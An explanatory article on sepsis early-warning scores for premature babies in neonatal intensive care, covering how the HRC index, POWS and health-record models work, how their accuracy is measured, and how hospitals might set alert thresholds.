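# Algorithmic monitoring in neonatal intensive care and what it teaches about human oversight

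## What is monitored in a premature baby, and why sepsis is hard to see

A neonatal intensive care unit (NICU) is a hospital ward for newborn babies who need constant treatment or observation. Many are there because they were born preterm, before 37 weeks of pregnancy. *From Gram-Negative Neonatal Sepsis to Neurodevelopmental Impairment* puts the number of preterm births worldwide at 13.4 million in 2020. Bedside monitors track each baby's heart, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. Since the early 2000s, some units have also run software that uses the same readings to estimate how likely a baby is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

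Developers built much of that software for babies of very low birth weight, under 1,500 g. Ruether, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Decrease in healthcare-associated infection rates in preterm infants*, analysed records of 118,214 such babies in German units between 2008 and 2022. Half weighed 1,120 g or less at birth. About 61% had a central line (a thin tube running into a large vein) for at least a day, and 43% spent at least a day on a ventilator with a tube in the windpipe. These devices keep babies alive but also give bacteria a way into the body.

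The bedside signals come from a few simple sensors. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heartbeat and track breathing through small changes in electrical resistance as the chest moves. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate SpO2, the oxygen saturation of the blood. Computers can store these signals in fine detail. In *Organism- and Mortality-Specific Cardiorespiratory Patterns in Late-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, Ambalavanan, Travers and colleagues used readings taken every two seconds from 365 babies.

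Even detailed signals can be inaccurate. Williams, Ascherl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* that movement and poor circulation disturb the signals, and that sensors can injure very immature skin. They describe a comparison of 27,237 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, in which the oximeters failed international accuracy standards at saturations below 91%, the range where readings matter most.

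### Early-onset and late-onset sepsis

Neonatologists divide sepsis by when it starts, because the timing suggests where the bacteria came from. Early-onset sepsis appears in about the first 72 hours of life, and the baby usually acquires it from the mother around birth. Late-onset sepsis appears after that, and in a NICU it typically comes from the hospital environment or from bacteria that live on skin, often through a line or tube.

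Late-onset sepsis is common in the smallest babies, though reported rates vary with the country and with which cases are counted. Ruether and colleagues found hospital-acquired sepsis in 11.5% of the German babies, including cases with no laboratory evidence of bacteria. The rate per day in hospital fell by a third over the 15 years. Rugolo, Bentlin and colleagues (2025), in *Quality improvement initiative to reduce late-onset sepsis*, counted only cases confirmed by blood culture and still found rates of 27% in 2020 and 22% in 2023 in 12 Brazilian units. They cite a rate of 8.9% in a network of 118,650 very preterm babies, rising to 32% among those born before 24 weeks. In that network, 78% of babies with late-onset sepsis survived, compared with 95% of the others.

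The first signs of sepsis are vague. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* (De Rose, Ronchetti and colleagues, 2024) lists a growing need for oxygen, pauses in breathing (apnea), sluggishness, trouble feeding, unstable temperature, and blood sugar that is too high or too low. Fever occurs in fewer than 10% of newborns with sepsis, according to *Unrecognized Neonatal Sepsis*, a safety notice for hospitals from Children's Hospital Association. Most of the other signs are also common in any baby whose lungs and brain are immature. *Clinical and vital sign changes associated with late-onset sepsis* (Sullivan, Nagraj and colleagues, 2021) notes that infection and non-infectious conditions both cause frequent clinical changes in premature babies and are difficult to tell apart.

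### No firm answer to check against

When doctors suspect sepsis, they carry out a sepsis evaluation, in which they examine the baby, take blood for culture and usually start antibiotics without waiting for the result. The culture takes time because the blood must be incubated until any bacteria in it have multiplied enough to detect. *Revisiting time to blood culture positivity* (Graf, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 264 positive cultures from one American unit. Sixty percent had turned positive by 24 hours, 84% by 36 hours and all by 48 hours.

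Minotti, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Neonatal sepsis definitions for randomised–controlled trials*, report that typically about 15% of babies evaluated for sepsis have a positive culture, but warn against reading this as the share who truly have the disease. A culture can miss an infection. Laboratory work reviewed in *Culture-Negative Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* suggests that 1 ml of blood is enough to detect even sparse bacteria, but a smaller sample may not be, and these babies have little blood to spare. A culture can also be positive without an infection if the sample is contaminated. Coagulase-negative staphylococci, a group of ordinary skin bacteria, are both the most common contaminant and the most common cause of late-onset sepsis.

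In *Diagnosis of Neonatal Late-Onset Infection in Very Preterm Infant*, Bury, Leroux and colleagues (2021) gave five specialists the records of 48 very preterm babies who had been treated for suspected late-onset sepsis. The records ran from five days before antibiotics to five days after and included culture results, so the specialists had more information than anyone at the bedside. All five agreed on 15 of the 48 babies. Their overall agreement was 0.41 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

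Official definitions did worse when applied to the same 48 babies. The one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention yielded 13 cases of sepsis, and three others, from American, German and Canadian bodies, yielded 28, 41 and 46. The definitions differ in how they treat skin bacteria and babies who look infected but have negative cultures.

The sample contained only babies whom doctors had already treated for days, so it left out those who were clearly not infected. Agreement across a whole unit would presumably be higher. The specialists' judgments were associated with outcomes they had not seen. Death or chronic lung disease followed in 28 of the 36 babies whom the majority judged infected and in 3 of the 12 they doubted. The most visible sign, episodes of apnea, slow heart rate or low oxygen, did not separate the two groups. It occurred in 31 of the 36 and in all 12 of the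 doubtful cases.

Whether a case is recorded as sepsis also depends partly on the doctor's decision to treat it, which affects any attempt to build or test a risk score. In the German surveillance data, 51% of sepsis episodes had no positive culture, and such an episode counts only if the baby received at least five days of treatment. A score that does well against these labels is therefore partly predicting which babies doctors will treat.

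### Treating too late and treating for nothing

Delays in treating sepsis can be fatal. De Rose and colleagues write that in the most fragile babies, mild symptoms can progress to death in less than 24 hours, especially with Gram-negative bacteria such as *E. coli*. Ambalavanan and colleagues found that 22.7% of babies with Gram-negative late-onset sepsis died, compared with 4.6% of those with coagulase-negative staphylococci. *Surviving Sepsis in a Referral Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2020) covers 1,946 sepsis evaluations, of which 128 were culture-proven episodes. Among these, a longer wait for the first antibiotic dose was associated with higher odds of death within 14 days (odds ratio 1.47).

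That result is often the implicit argument for early-warning software, but it supports the software only indirectly. The researchers measured delay from the moment a doctor ordered a culture or an antibiotic, so they captured the harm of acting slowly once sepsis was already suspected. A warning score is supposed to make doctors suspect it sooner.

Doctors treat on weak evidence because a missed case can be catastrophic. *Long-term sustainability and safety of a delivery-based early-onset sepsis evaluation strategy* (May, Zevallos Barboza and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of very low birth weight babies in the United States receive antibiotics for fear of early-onset sepsis. In the Brazilian network, over the decade to 2020, 54% received them in the first three days, while 1.5% had proven early-onset sepsis.

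The harm from this is real but harder to measure. Antibiotics kill helpful gut bacteria along with dangerous ones and leave room for harmful species to multiply. Doctors worry most about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of the bowel becomes inflamed and dies. *Digging deeper into necrotizing enterocolitis* cites a study of 4,932 very low birth weight babies in which five or more days of early antibiotics was associated with about twice the odds of the disease, though the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 5.06. *The double-edged sword of early antibiotic exposure in extremely preterm infants* lists some studies that found no link and several that found a protective effect. Sicker babies tend to get longer courses, so any such comparison can easily mislead. Antibiotic resistance is a further harm, and it affects other patients too. *Increased antibiotic resistance in preterm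 neonates under early antibiotic use* reports it in preterm babies themselves.

Duration seems to matter a lot. *Brief early antibiotic exposure (≤2 days) is not associated with disruption* found no disturbance of gut flora after courses of two days or less. If that holds up, a false alarm does little harm when doctors stop the drugs after a negative culture, and much more when they continue for a week "to be safe". Better evidence on the first days of life should come from a randomised trial comparing antibiotics with placebo in 802 babies under 1,000 g, described in Yale Medicine's *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes Trial (NANO)*.

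### Alarms, scores and calculators

Neonatal units use three quite different kinds of system with these babies, and people arguing about "the algorithm" go wrong when they confuse them.

A threshold alarm sounds when one vital sign crosses a set limit, for example when SpO2 falls below 88%. It indicates the baby's state at that moment but does not provide a diagnosis. Staff must respond within seconds or minutes, but because many alarms need no action, they can become slower to respond, which is known as alarm fatigue.

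A continuously updated risk score combines several features of the recorded signals into one number. The HRC index, sold as the HeRO score, uses heart rate patterns, and the later POWS adds SpO2. A high value means sepsis has become more likely, and someone then has to decide whether to examine the baby, take blood or wait.

A one-time risk calculator needs no monitor. In the best-known example, from the American health system Kaiser Permanente, staff enter facts about the mother, the birth and the baby's condition in the first 12 hours, and the calculator gives a probability of early-onset sepsis per 1,000 births. It applies only to babies born at 34 weeks or later, which excludes most of the babies described above. Doctors use it mainly to spare babies antibiotics, so the main concern is that an infection will go untreated.

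### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a score classifies 1,000 babies, of whom 100 have sepsis. The counts are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected babies the score flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of unaffected babies it does not flag (720 of 900, also 80%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged babies who have the condition (80 of 260, or 31%).

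Of the three, the positive predictive value matters most to a nurse looking at a flag, and it depends heavily on how rare the condition is. A score that runs all day has to detect a much rarer event than "sepsis at some point during the stay". Ruether and colleagues counted 3.63 episodes per 1,000 patient days, or about 36 in 10,000. If a score judged each of those 10,000 days separately with the same 80% sensitivity and specificity, it would correctly flag 29 days and wrongly flag about 1,990, so roughly one flag in 70 would be right.

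Two further measures apply to the score itself, before anyone picks a cut-off. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen affected baby has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Williams and colleagues give an AUC of 0.79 for pulse oximeters at detecting saturations beyond preset limits, and call that fair. The second measure, calibration, is how closely the stated risks match the actual rates of sepsis. Among babies with a stated risk of 5%, about 5 in 100 should turn out to have it. A score can rank babies well and still be badly calibrated. For example, doubling every stated risk in a well-calibrated score would make every probability wrong without changing the AUC.

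All of these measures depend on knowing whether each baby has sepsis. Of the 48 babies in Bury and colleagues' study, 13 or 46 would count as having sepsis depending on the definition, so a score's sensitivity could change with the definition even if the score itself stayed the same.

### Who has to notice

A baby born at 26 weeks cannot say that it feels worse, so a nurse, doctor or parent has to notice the change. According to the Children's Hospital Association, people can miss it because it starts too gradually to register, because staff leave out details at handover, or because they attribute the signs to another cause. Heavy workloads also make changes easier to miss. Three quarters of the Brazilian units ran at 90% occupancy or more, and one nursing technician often watched three or more beds, although the health ministry recommends two.

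Sepsis can also kill a very preterm baby within a day of the first mild signs. In Graf and colleagues' unit, 40% of the cultures that eventually turned positive were still negative at 24 hours. Clinicians therefore have to decide whether to follow or override a risk score before they have the culture result, and if the culture stays negative, they may never learn whether they were right.

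## Turning vital signs into a sepsis risk score

The HRC index is based on a pattern that University of Virginia researchers noticed in premature babies' heart rates. A healthy baby's heart constantly speeds up and slows down slightly because two branches of the nervous system send it opposing signals. Early in sepsis, this variation fades, apart from brief dips in heart rate. Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring*, recalls that many of the dips were too small to set off a slow-heart-rate alarm, and that distressed fetuses show the same pattern. Staff can't easily see the pattern on an ordinary bedside monitor because the readings go by too quickly.

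Sullivan and Fairchild (2024), in *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, describe a likely cause of the repeated dips in heart rate. In mice, injections of bacteria set off such dips, and atropine, a drug that blocks signals from the vagus nerve, prevented them. The vagus nerve slows the heart, and its signals also make immune cells release fewer inflammatory chemicals. The dips may therefore be a by-product of a reflex that limits inflammation.

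Sullivan and Fairchild were responding to an experiment on newborn piglets, in which a bacterial toxin raised the heart rate and that rise accounted for the whole fall in heart rate variability. The piglets were full-term, and premature babies seem to react differently. If they reacted the same way, staff could look for a fast heart rate instead of using a score. During the randomised trial of the HRC index, however, the average heart rate near a sepsis diagnosis rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute, while the average score rose visibly.

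### Why an ordinary measure of variability fails

The usual measure of variability is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of readings from their average. Researchers often apply it to the intervals between successive heartbeats. Fading variation lowers the standard deviation, but dips in heart rate raise it again.

Two invented recordings of 100 heartbeats, one healthy and one septic, both have a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds, though the septic one is almost completely flat. In the healthy recording, half the intervals between beats last 390 milliseconds and half last 410, in random order. In the septic recording, 95 intervals stay within 1 millisecond of 400, and five in a row last 446, briefly lowering the heart rate from 150 beats per minute to about 135.

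Real recordings show the same effect. Sullivan and Fairchild plot heart rates around the time of 301 episodes of culture-positive sepsis in very low birth weight babies. The standard deviation rose slightly before diagnosis, as dips became more common, whereas an alarm for low variability is triggered by a fall.

Hicks and Fairchild (2013), in *HeRO monitoring in the NICU*, explain that the developers therefore added two more measures, sample asymmetry and sample entropy.

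Sample asymmetry compares how much the heart slows with how much it speeds up. The calculation squares the distance of each interval between heartbeats from the median, then divides the total for the longer intervals by the total for the shorter ones. A value near 1 indicates balance. Dips in heart rate raise the value because the intervals are longer when the heart beats more slowly.

Sample entropy measures how irregular a signal is. Richman, Lake and Moorman (2004), in *Sample Entropy*, define it in terms of short runs of consecutive readings, often two at a time. Two runs match if none of their corresponding readings differ by more than a set tolerance. The software counts the matching pairs (B), extends every run by one reading, and counts the pairs that still match (A). Then:

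sample entropy = −ln(A/B)

If 900 of 1,000 matching pairs still match after the extension, the entropy is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If only 500 do, it is about 0.69. A low value normally means the signal repeats itself and is easy to predict.

Dips disturb this measure too, but in a way that helps detect sepsis. Researchers usually set the tolerance at a fifth of the standard deviation. Dips inflate the standard deviation and so widen the tolerance, which makes nearly every flat stretch match every other and lowers the entropy towards zero. Richman and colleagues warn that a low value caused by spikes does not necessarily reflect order in the signal. The developers, however, were looking for flat recordings with spikes as a sign of sepsis. *Sample entropy analysis of neonatal heart rate variability* (2002) applied the measure to 89 consecutive admissions to one unit, which included 21 episodes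 of sepsis.

The two invented recordings come out as follows.

| | Healthy recording | Septic recording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Sample asymmetry | 1 | Far above 1 |
| Sample entropy | About 0.7 | About 0.02 |

According to Moorman, the standard deviation is still useful for detecting long recordings with low variability and no dips. Sample entropy could miss these because its tolerance shrinks with the standard deviation, so even tiny fluctuations count as irregular.

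### From three measurements to one number

The HRC index combines the three measurements by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The software multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. The total is the log-odds of sepsis, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of sepsis. The total can be any number, and it always converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

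The developers found the weights using recordings from more than 300 very low birth weight babies, who had more than 100 episodes of sepsis among them. Low standard deviation, high asymmetry and low entropy all raise the estimated probability of sepsis. The index is that probability divided by the average probability, so a baby with a score of 2 has twice the average risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. The developers then tested the index in another hospital's unit.

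The HeRO monitor updates its score every hour using the previous 12 hours of heartbeats, so a brief disturbance can affect the score for hours afterwards. Hicks and Fairchild report that anaesthesia for surgery raises the score quickly, and that the score returns to its earlier level 12 to 18 hours later if there are no complications.

Anaesthesia raises the score because the index measures a disturbance in how the nervous system controls the heart, and infection is only one cause of that. Atropine and muscle-paralysing drugs also raise the score, and bleeding in the brain can too. The steroid dexamethasone lowers it. The index is an average risk for babies with similar heart rate patterns, and the software has no information about which of them recently had surgery.

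### Adding blood oxygen

Sepsis in premature babies often shows up first as trouble with breathing, which affects blood oxygen as well as heart rate. POWS uses both measurements, and it does not need the exact timing of each heartbeat because it works from the heart rate readings that ordinary monitors produce every few seconds.

Kumar, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations*, set out the calculation. The software divides the recording into 10-minute windows. For each window it computes four statistics for heart rate and the same four for SpO2:

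- The mean is the average level.
- The standard deviation is the spread around that level.
- Skewness is the lopsidedness of the readings. Dips in heart rate make it negative.
- Kurtosis is a measure of how much of the spread comes from a few extreme readings.

It also computes the cross-correlation of the two signals, which measures how closely they move together when one is shifted in time against the other. When a premature baby stops breathing, oxygen falls and the heart often slows at nearly the same time, so repeated pauses in breathing raise the cross-correlation.

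The developers dropped mean heart rate because it differed between hospitals and made predictions worse. The final model uses seven of the remaining statistics and allows for curved relationships, so both very low and very high values can raise the predicted risk.

A logistic regression turns these statistics into log-odds, as in the HRC index. Suppose the result for one window is −4.56. The rest is arithmetic:

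probability = 1 / (1 + e^4.56) = 0.0104

score = 0.0104 / 0.0026 = 4

The divisor, 0.0026, is the average daily risk of sepsis, or 0.26%. A score of 4 therefore means four times the average risk, which is still only about 1%. The score also depends on the babies whose data produced the average. In a unit where sepsis is half as common, a score of 4 would probably overstate the absolute risk.

When the risk is this low, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the score by a nearly constant factor. An increase of 0.69 roughly doubles the score, so log-odds of −3.87 give a score of about 8.

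A single 10-minute window can be misleading, for example if a nurse is moving the baby. The original version of POWS therefore averages its results over four hours and adjusts them to match the observed rates of sepsis. The developers chose four hours as a compromise, because longer averaging separated septic from non-septic periods better overall but flattened the rise just before a diagnosis.

### How well POWS did in three units

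The developers fitted the model to data from 923 very low birth weight babies at the University of Virginia, then tested it at hospitals in New York and St. Louis. They counted the 24 hours before a positive blood culture as sepsis if doctors then gave at least five days of antibiotics. They left out the week after each episode and treated all other time as free of sepsis.

Kumar and colleagues report AUCs of 0.780 to 0.808 across the three units. Only the New York and St. Louis results count as external validation, and those tests were not entirely independent because the developers had compared data from all three units when they decided to drop mean heart rate.

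POWS relied mostly on heart rate. In the Virginia data, removing SpO2 from the model lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, while removing heart rate lowered it by about 0.11. A neural network and two methods based on decision trees did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, so the developers kept the simpler method. Replacing the heart rate from chest electrodes with the pulse rate from the oximeter lowered the AUC by at most 0.013, so a hospital with few resources could probably run POWS from the oximeter alone.

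The average score rose from 2.5 to 4.8 over the 24 hours before the blood culture. That is encouraging for an early-warning system, though many babies' scores may have barely moved. The starting score of 2.5 was already well above average, so part of the score's accuracy comes from identifying babies who are always at high risk.

### Why a more accurate score can be less useful

Some of that constant risk can be detected without a monitor. In the Virginia data, a model that used only birth weight, sex and age had an AUC about 0.04 lower than that of POWS. Adding these three variables to POWS raised its AUC, but the developers left them out.

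The AUC measures how often a model ranks a septic moment above a non-septic one, including when the two moments come from different babies or different months. A 700 g baby in the second week of life is at much higher risk than a 1,400 g baby who is nearly ready to go home, so a model can get many such comparisons right from birth weight and age alone. But birth weight never changes and age changes slowly, so a nurse can't use either to tell whether something has happened since this morning.

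These facts also weaken the part of the score that does change. The smallest and youngest babies tend to have the most unstable heart rates and oxygen levels, so the two kinds of information overlap. Once the model includes birth weight and age, the regression probably gives less weight to the monitor signals, so the same deterioration changes the score less. Suppose a worsening signal adds 1.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the score by about four. If the new weights reduce that to 0.9, the same change multiplies the score by only about two and a half. The developers found that POWS detected fewer cases of sepsis for any given number of alerts when it included birth weight, sex and age.

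*Apnea, Intermittent Hypoxemia, and Bradycardia Events Predict Late-Onset Sepsis in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Kausch, Lake and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in 719 babies born before 29 weeks. Postmenstrual age alone gave an AUC of 0.739. Adding ventilator use and daily measures of breathing pauses, slow heart rate and low oxygen raised it to 0.783, so the monitors seem to contribute little when judged by AUC alone.

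The changes over time were more informative. Among babies who were not on a ventilator, breathing pauses and slow-heart-rate episodes became more frequent in the day or two before diagnosis. Long spells of low oxygen were also associated with sepsis in these babies, but they did not get longer as it approached, so they help identify which babies are at risk but not when to act.

### Models built on health records

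Many hospitals do not store monitor signals every few seconds, but almost all keep electronic health records. In *Machine learning models for early sepsis recognition in the neonatal intensive care unit* (2019), Masino, Harris and colleagues tried to predict sepsis from these records. They used data from 618 babies at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with up to 36 pieces of information for each case, including hourly vital signs, blood tests, nurses' observations and whether the baby had a central line.

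The researchers trained eight kinds of model to distinguish 44-hour periods ending four hours before an evaluation that led to a sepsis diagnosis from 44-hour periods at least ten days from any evaluation. Six performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.83 for culture-positive sepsis. The researchers caution that results could be worse in practice, because a working system would also have to handle the difficult days around other evaluations, which they had left out.

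Cao, Masino and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate constant from changing risk at the same hospital. In *Aligning prediction models with clinical information needs*, they started from how doctors and nurses there described their reasoning. Staff first identify "watchers", babies who might become infected, and then look for signs of infection in them.

Cao and colleagues built a model for each step. They trained the baseline model on all 28 available pieces of information, using records from 12 hours before staff recognised sepsis. They trained the diagnostic model on 14 that change quickly, mostly vital signs, using records from the moment of recognition. The combined system flagged a baby only if both models did. For comparison, they also trained a single model on everything at once. The table gives the results one hour before staff recognised sepsis, for the better-performing of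 two statistical methods.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model alone | 85% | 67% | 0.86 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 77% | 74% | 0.83 |
| Both in sequence | 72% | 84% | Not given |
| Single model | 77% | 83% | 0.87 |

The two-step system missed more cases than the single model at almost the same specificity. Some loss of sensitivity was unavoidable because both models had to flag a baby, so the combined sensitivity could not exceed the diagnostic model's 77%. The researchers had hoped the second step would compensate by removing many false alarms. If the two models had raised false alarms independently, specificity would have reached about 91%. It reached 84%, so the models often raised false alarms for the same babies.

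The comparison covers only one choice of cut-offs, and lower ones might have narrowed the gap. It also cannot show how many false alarms a ward would get, because the researchers chose to make half of their observations sepsis cases. The baseline model's AUC was almost as high as the single model's, even though it was trained on information from half a day earlier. The baseline model also used vital signs, so it did not measure only constant risk, but the result fits the evidence from POWS that a good AUC may depend little on recent changes.

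### Do these models just repeat what doctors suspect?

Moorman has a more basic objection to models built on health records, which contain what staff chose to measure and write down. If a doctor orders a blood count because a baby looks unwell, the order is a sign that someone is already worried. A model that uses the order may do well in a study but be useless on the ward, because it warns staff of an illness they already suspect. Moorman cites Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who found that much of the predictive power of hospital records lay in what doctors ordered on the day of admission. Moorman has a stake in this argument as a developer of the rival HRC index, but the Philadelphia data allow a partial check of the objection.

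Some of the data support the objection. Masino and colleagues report that a white blood cell count was missing from 74% of the sepsis-free periods but only 45% of those before culture-positive sepsis. A hospital that ignored the results and treated the existence of a count as a warning would flag 55% of the culture-positive cases and 26% of the sepsis-free periods, hours before the formal evaluation. Sicker babies have more routine blood tests, so suspicion of sepsis does not explain the whole gap.

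The models also tended to do slightly better when the researchers added babies with negative cultures whom doctors had treated for at least five days. The best six models then had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87. Masino and colleagues suggest that most of these babies really were infected and that the models benefited from more examples. But these labels, like those in the German surveillance data, depend on doctors' decisions to treat, and the models may partly have been predicting those decisions.

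Other results count against the objection. The researchers removed inputs group by group from one model with an AUC of 0.86. Without age, blood counts, other illnesses, nurses' observations, central lines and breathing support, the AUC was still 0.84, so the remaining vital signs must have carried much of the information. However, the list of removed inputs does not include glucose, creatinine and bicarbonate, which staff had also ordered more often before sepsis, so the test does not fully rule out the objection.

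A central line was the strongest single predictor of culture-positive sepsis, multiplying the odds by about six in the logistic regression. A doctor decides whether to insert the line, so its presence partly reflects the doctor's judgment. But the line can also cause infection, so a model that uses it relies on more than a doctor's suspicion.

Cao and colleagues left out all laboratory results, partly because ordering a test could reveal a doctor's concern, and their single model still had an AUC of 0.87. However, they tested it only at one hour before staff recognized sepsis, when staff might already have been reacting to the baby's condition. One of its most important inputs was the concentration of oxygen they were giving. Doctors' suspicions probably explain some, but not most, of the Philadelphia models' accuracy.

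Scores based on monitor signals have this problem too, but to a lesser degree. Ventilators and drugs alter the signals, and the recorded time of each sepsis case depends on when a doctor decides to take blood. The breathing pauses that raise POWS are also among the signs that make staff suspect sepsis.

A tougher test is to use the score only on babies whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. If the score only reflected that suspicion, it should do no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues ran this test on 191 sepsis evaluations in St. Louis, retrospectively calculating POWS from monitor data for the hour before each one. Twenty-one of the evaluations ended in a sepsis diagnosis. The AUC was 0.744, with a wide confidence interval of 0.608 to 0.870, and the score worked much better in the least mature babies than in those near or past term. The monitor signals therefore seem to add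 information beyond doctors' suspicion, at least in the least mature babies.

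## Choosing a threshold and what a high score should trigger

A hospital that installs a sepsis score has to decide how high the score must be before staff act on it, and what they should do then. Both decisions depend on how often sepsis follows a high score. Sepsis rarely follows a high score on the HRC index, even though the index is well calibrated.

### Why most high scores are false alarms

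A hospital can convert an HRC index into an absolute risk by multiplying it by the average risk. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011), which reports the randomised trial of the index, puts the average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours at 0.62%.

| HRC index | Risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours | Babies with this score per case of sepsis |
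|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62% | 161 |
| 2 | 1.24% | 81 |
| 4 | 2.48% | 40 |
| 7 | 4.34% | 23 |

Even at a score of 7, the top of the monitor's scale, 22 of every 23 babies would not develop proven sepsis within a day. Moorman and colleagues found that the index's predicted risks agreed well with observed risks, so the high proportion without sepsis doesn't mean the index is wrong. A correct score of 4 means that about 39 babies in 40 will not have sepsis by the next day.

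High scores are also common. Among 1,022 babies at two hospitals where the developers worked on the index, a tenth of all scores were above 2. A unit caring for 20 such babies would have about two with scores above 2 at any moment, but only about one case of proven sepsis every eight days.

The same number indicates a lower risk on POWS, because the average risk underlying POWS is only 0.25% a day, according to *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis*. A hospital that switched to POWS and kept its old threshold would be responding to babies at less than half the risk.

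### High scores in ordinary use at Vanderbilt

Staff at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville copied the HRC index into the medical record twice a day. Researchers there later reviewed 127,673 of these scores, from 2,384 babies treated between January 2010 and June 2012. Forty-six of the babies had a late-onset bloodstream infection.

Most of the infected babies had no high score in the 48 hours before the evaluation that found the infection. Of the 46, 17 (37%) had at least one score of 2 or more, and 5 (11%) had at least one of 5 or more. With so few cases, the true share with a score of 2 or more could plausibly be from about 25% to 51%.

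Some of those 17 babies would have had a high score by chance. About 8% of all recorded scores were 2 or more, and there were normally four scores in 48 hours. A baby picked at random would therefore have had between an 8% and a 27% chance of at least one high score in that time, depending on how similar successive scores were.

Few babies with high scores had bloodstream infections either. Among babies whose score ever reached 2, 5% had an infection at any time during their stay, compared with 9% of those who reached 5 and 1.9% of all babies. A high score therefore carried some information, but the researchers concluded that the index had limited ability to detect these infections.

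Several features of the study probably made the index look worse than it is. The study used only two of each day's 24 hourly values, which left out any rise that began after the last entry. It included babies throughout the unit, although the developers designed the index for those of very low birth weight. Only bloodstream infections counted, so a high score in a baby with a dying bowel was recorded as a false alarm. Other features could have made the index look better. A high score counted in its favour even if the infection came weeks earlier or later, and staff could see the scores and may have taken some cultures because of them.

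Moorman accepts that most positives are false because sepsis is rare, but gives the Vanderbilt study little weight, describing it as a review of a small subset of scores from one centre. Moorman argues that a randomised trial settles whether a score helps babies, whatever the score's sensitivity. That is partly fair, but the trial set no threshold, so a hospital that wants one still needs to know how many cases that threshold would miss.

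### What counts as a correct warning

In *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score*, Kausch, Slevin and colleagues (2024) looked at what was happening to babies when POWS rose sharply. They calculated the scores of 806 very low birth weight babies in Virginia and St. Louis after the babies had left the unit, so the scores could not have influenced care. They defined a spike as a rise above 6 after at least five days below it. Only 1.9% of scores were above 6, and that threshold had a sensitivity of 58% for culture-positive sepsis.

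The researchers picked 111 spikes at random, one per baby. They matched each with a control time, when another baby of similar maturity and age had a score below 6. Reviewers who did not know which times were spikes then read the medical records for the five days centred on each time. The share of spikes that count as correct depends on which events one accepts.

| Event within the five days | Near spikes | Near control times |
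|---|---|---|
| Sepsis with a positive blood culture | 9% | 3% |
| The above, or another infection treated for at least five days | 21% | 11% |
| The above, or necrotizing enterocolitis or a perforated bowel | 31% | 12% |
| Any evaluation for suspected infection | 52% | 24% |
| Any significant event | 77% | 50% |

The positive predictive value of the same 111 spikes therefore ranges from 9% to 77%. The study's summary gives 52% for "suspected or confirmed infection", but that includes 20 spikes that occurred around the time of a suspected sepsis that doctors then ruled out. The 77% may be the relevant figure for a nurse deciding whether to check on the baby, but the first two rows matter more for a doctor deciding whether to give a week of antibiotics.

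Half of the control times also had a significant event nearby, because very premature babies have so many problems, so much of the 77% would have turned up around any date the researchers chose.

The time window also makes a large difference. The average score at a spike was 7, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.75% over the next 24 hours, yet 9% of spikes had confirmed sepsis nearby, partly because the reviewers searched five days instead of one. A new rise after five quiet days may also be a stronger sign of sepsis than another high reading in a baby whose score is always above 6.

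Two of the five days came before the spike, so for any evaluation on those days the spike came too late to be a warning. Of the 58 spikes near an evaluation for infection, 32 came before the doctor ordered the blood culture, typically by 18.5 hours. So 29% of all the spikes gave advance notice that doctors would suspect an infection, and fewer gave advance notice of a real one. The researchers also left out babies who died within three days of a spike, who may have had the most to gain from a warning.

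Kausch and colleagues counted 475 spikes in 30,666 patient days. At that rate, a unit with 20 very low birth weight babies would have one spike every 3.2 days, which seems manageable. If the daily risk of proven sepsis is 0.25% per baby, the same unit would have a case about every 20 days, or one for every six spikes. Only 58% of cases would reach the threshold, so roughly one spike in 11 would accompany proven sepsis, which matches the 9% in the chart review.

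The researchers suggest that POWS could also warn of breathing problems without infection. Breathing got worse near 34% of spikes and 18% of control times. But among babies with no suspected infection, worse breathing or more frequent apnea was about as common near spikes (24%) as near control times (25%). The extra breathing trouble near spikes seems to have occurred mostly in babies with suspected infection.

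The evidence is better for one emergency, bleeding into the lungs. In *Predicting pulmonary hemorrhage in very low birth weight infants*, the median POWS rose from 2.0 to 5.4 over the 24 hours before diagnosis, while the median for comparison babies was 1.3. Such a rise would count as a false alarm for sepsis, but checking the baby would still have been worthwhile.

### Different responses need different thresholds

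Setting a threshold amounts to deciding how many unnecessary responses to accept to catch one case. If a unit would accept 50 unnecessary bedside examinations to examine one septic baby a day sooner, it should examine any baby whose risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. That risk corresponds to an HRC index of 3.2 or a POWS of about 8.

Antibiotics do more harm than an examination, so the unit might accept only 20 unnecessary courses for each septic baby treated sooner. The threshold is then 1 in 21, or 4.8%, which would need an HRC index of 7.7. The scale stops at 7, so at that ratio no score could justify antibiotics by itself.

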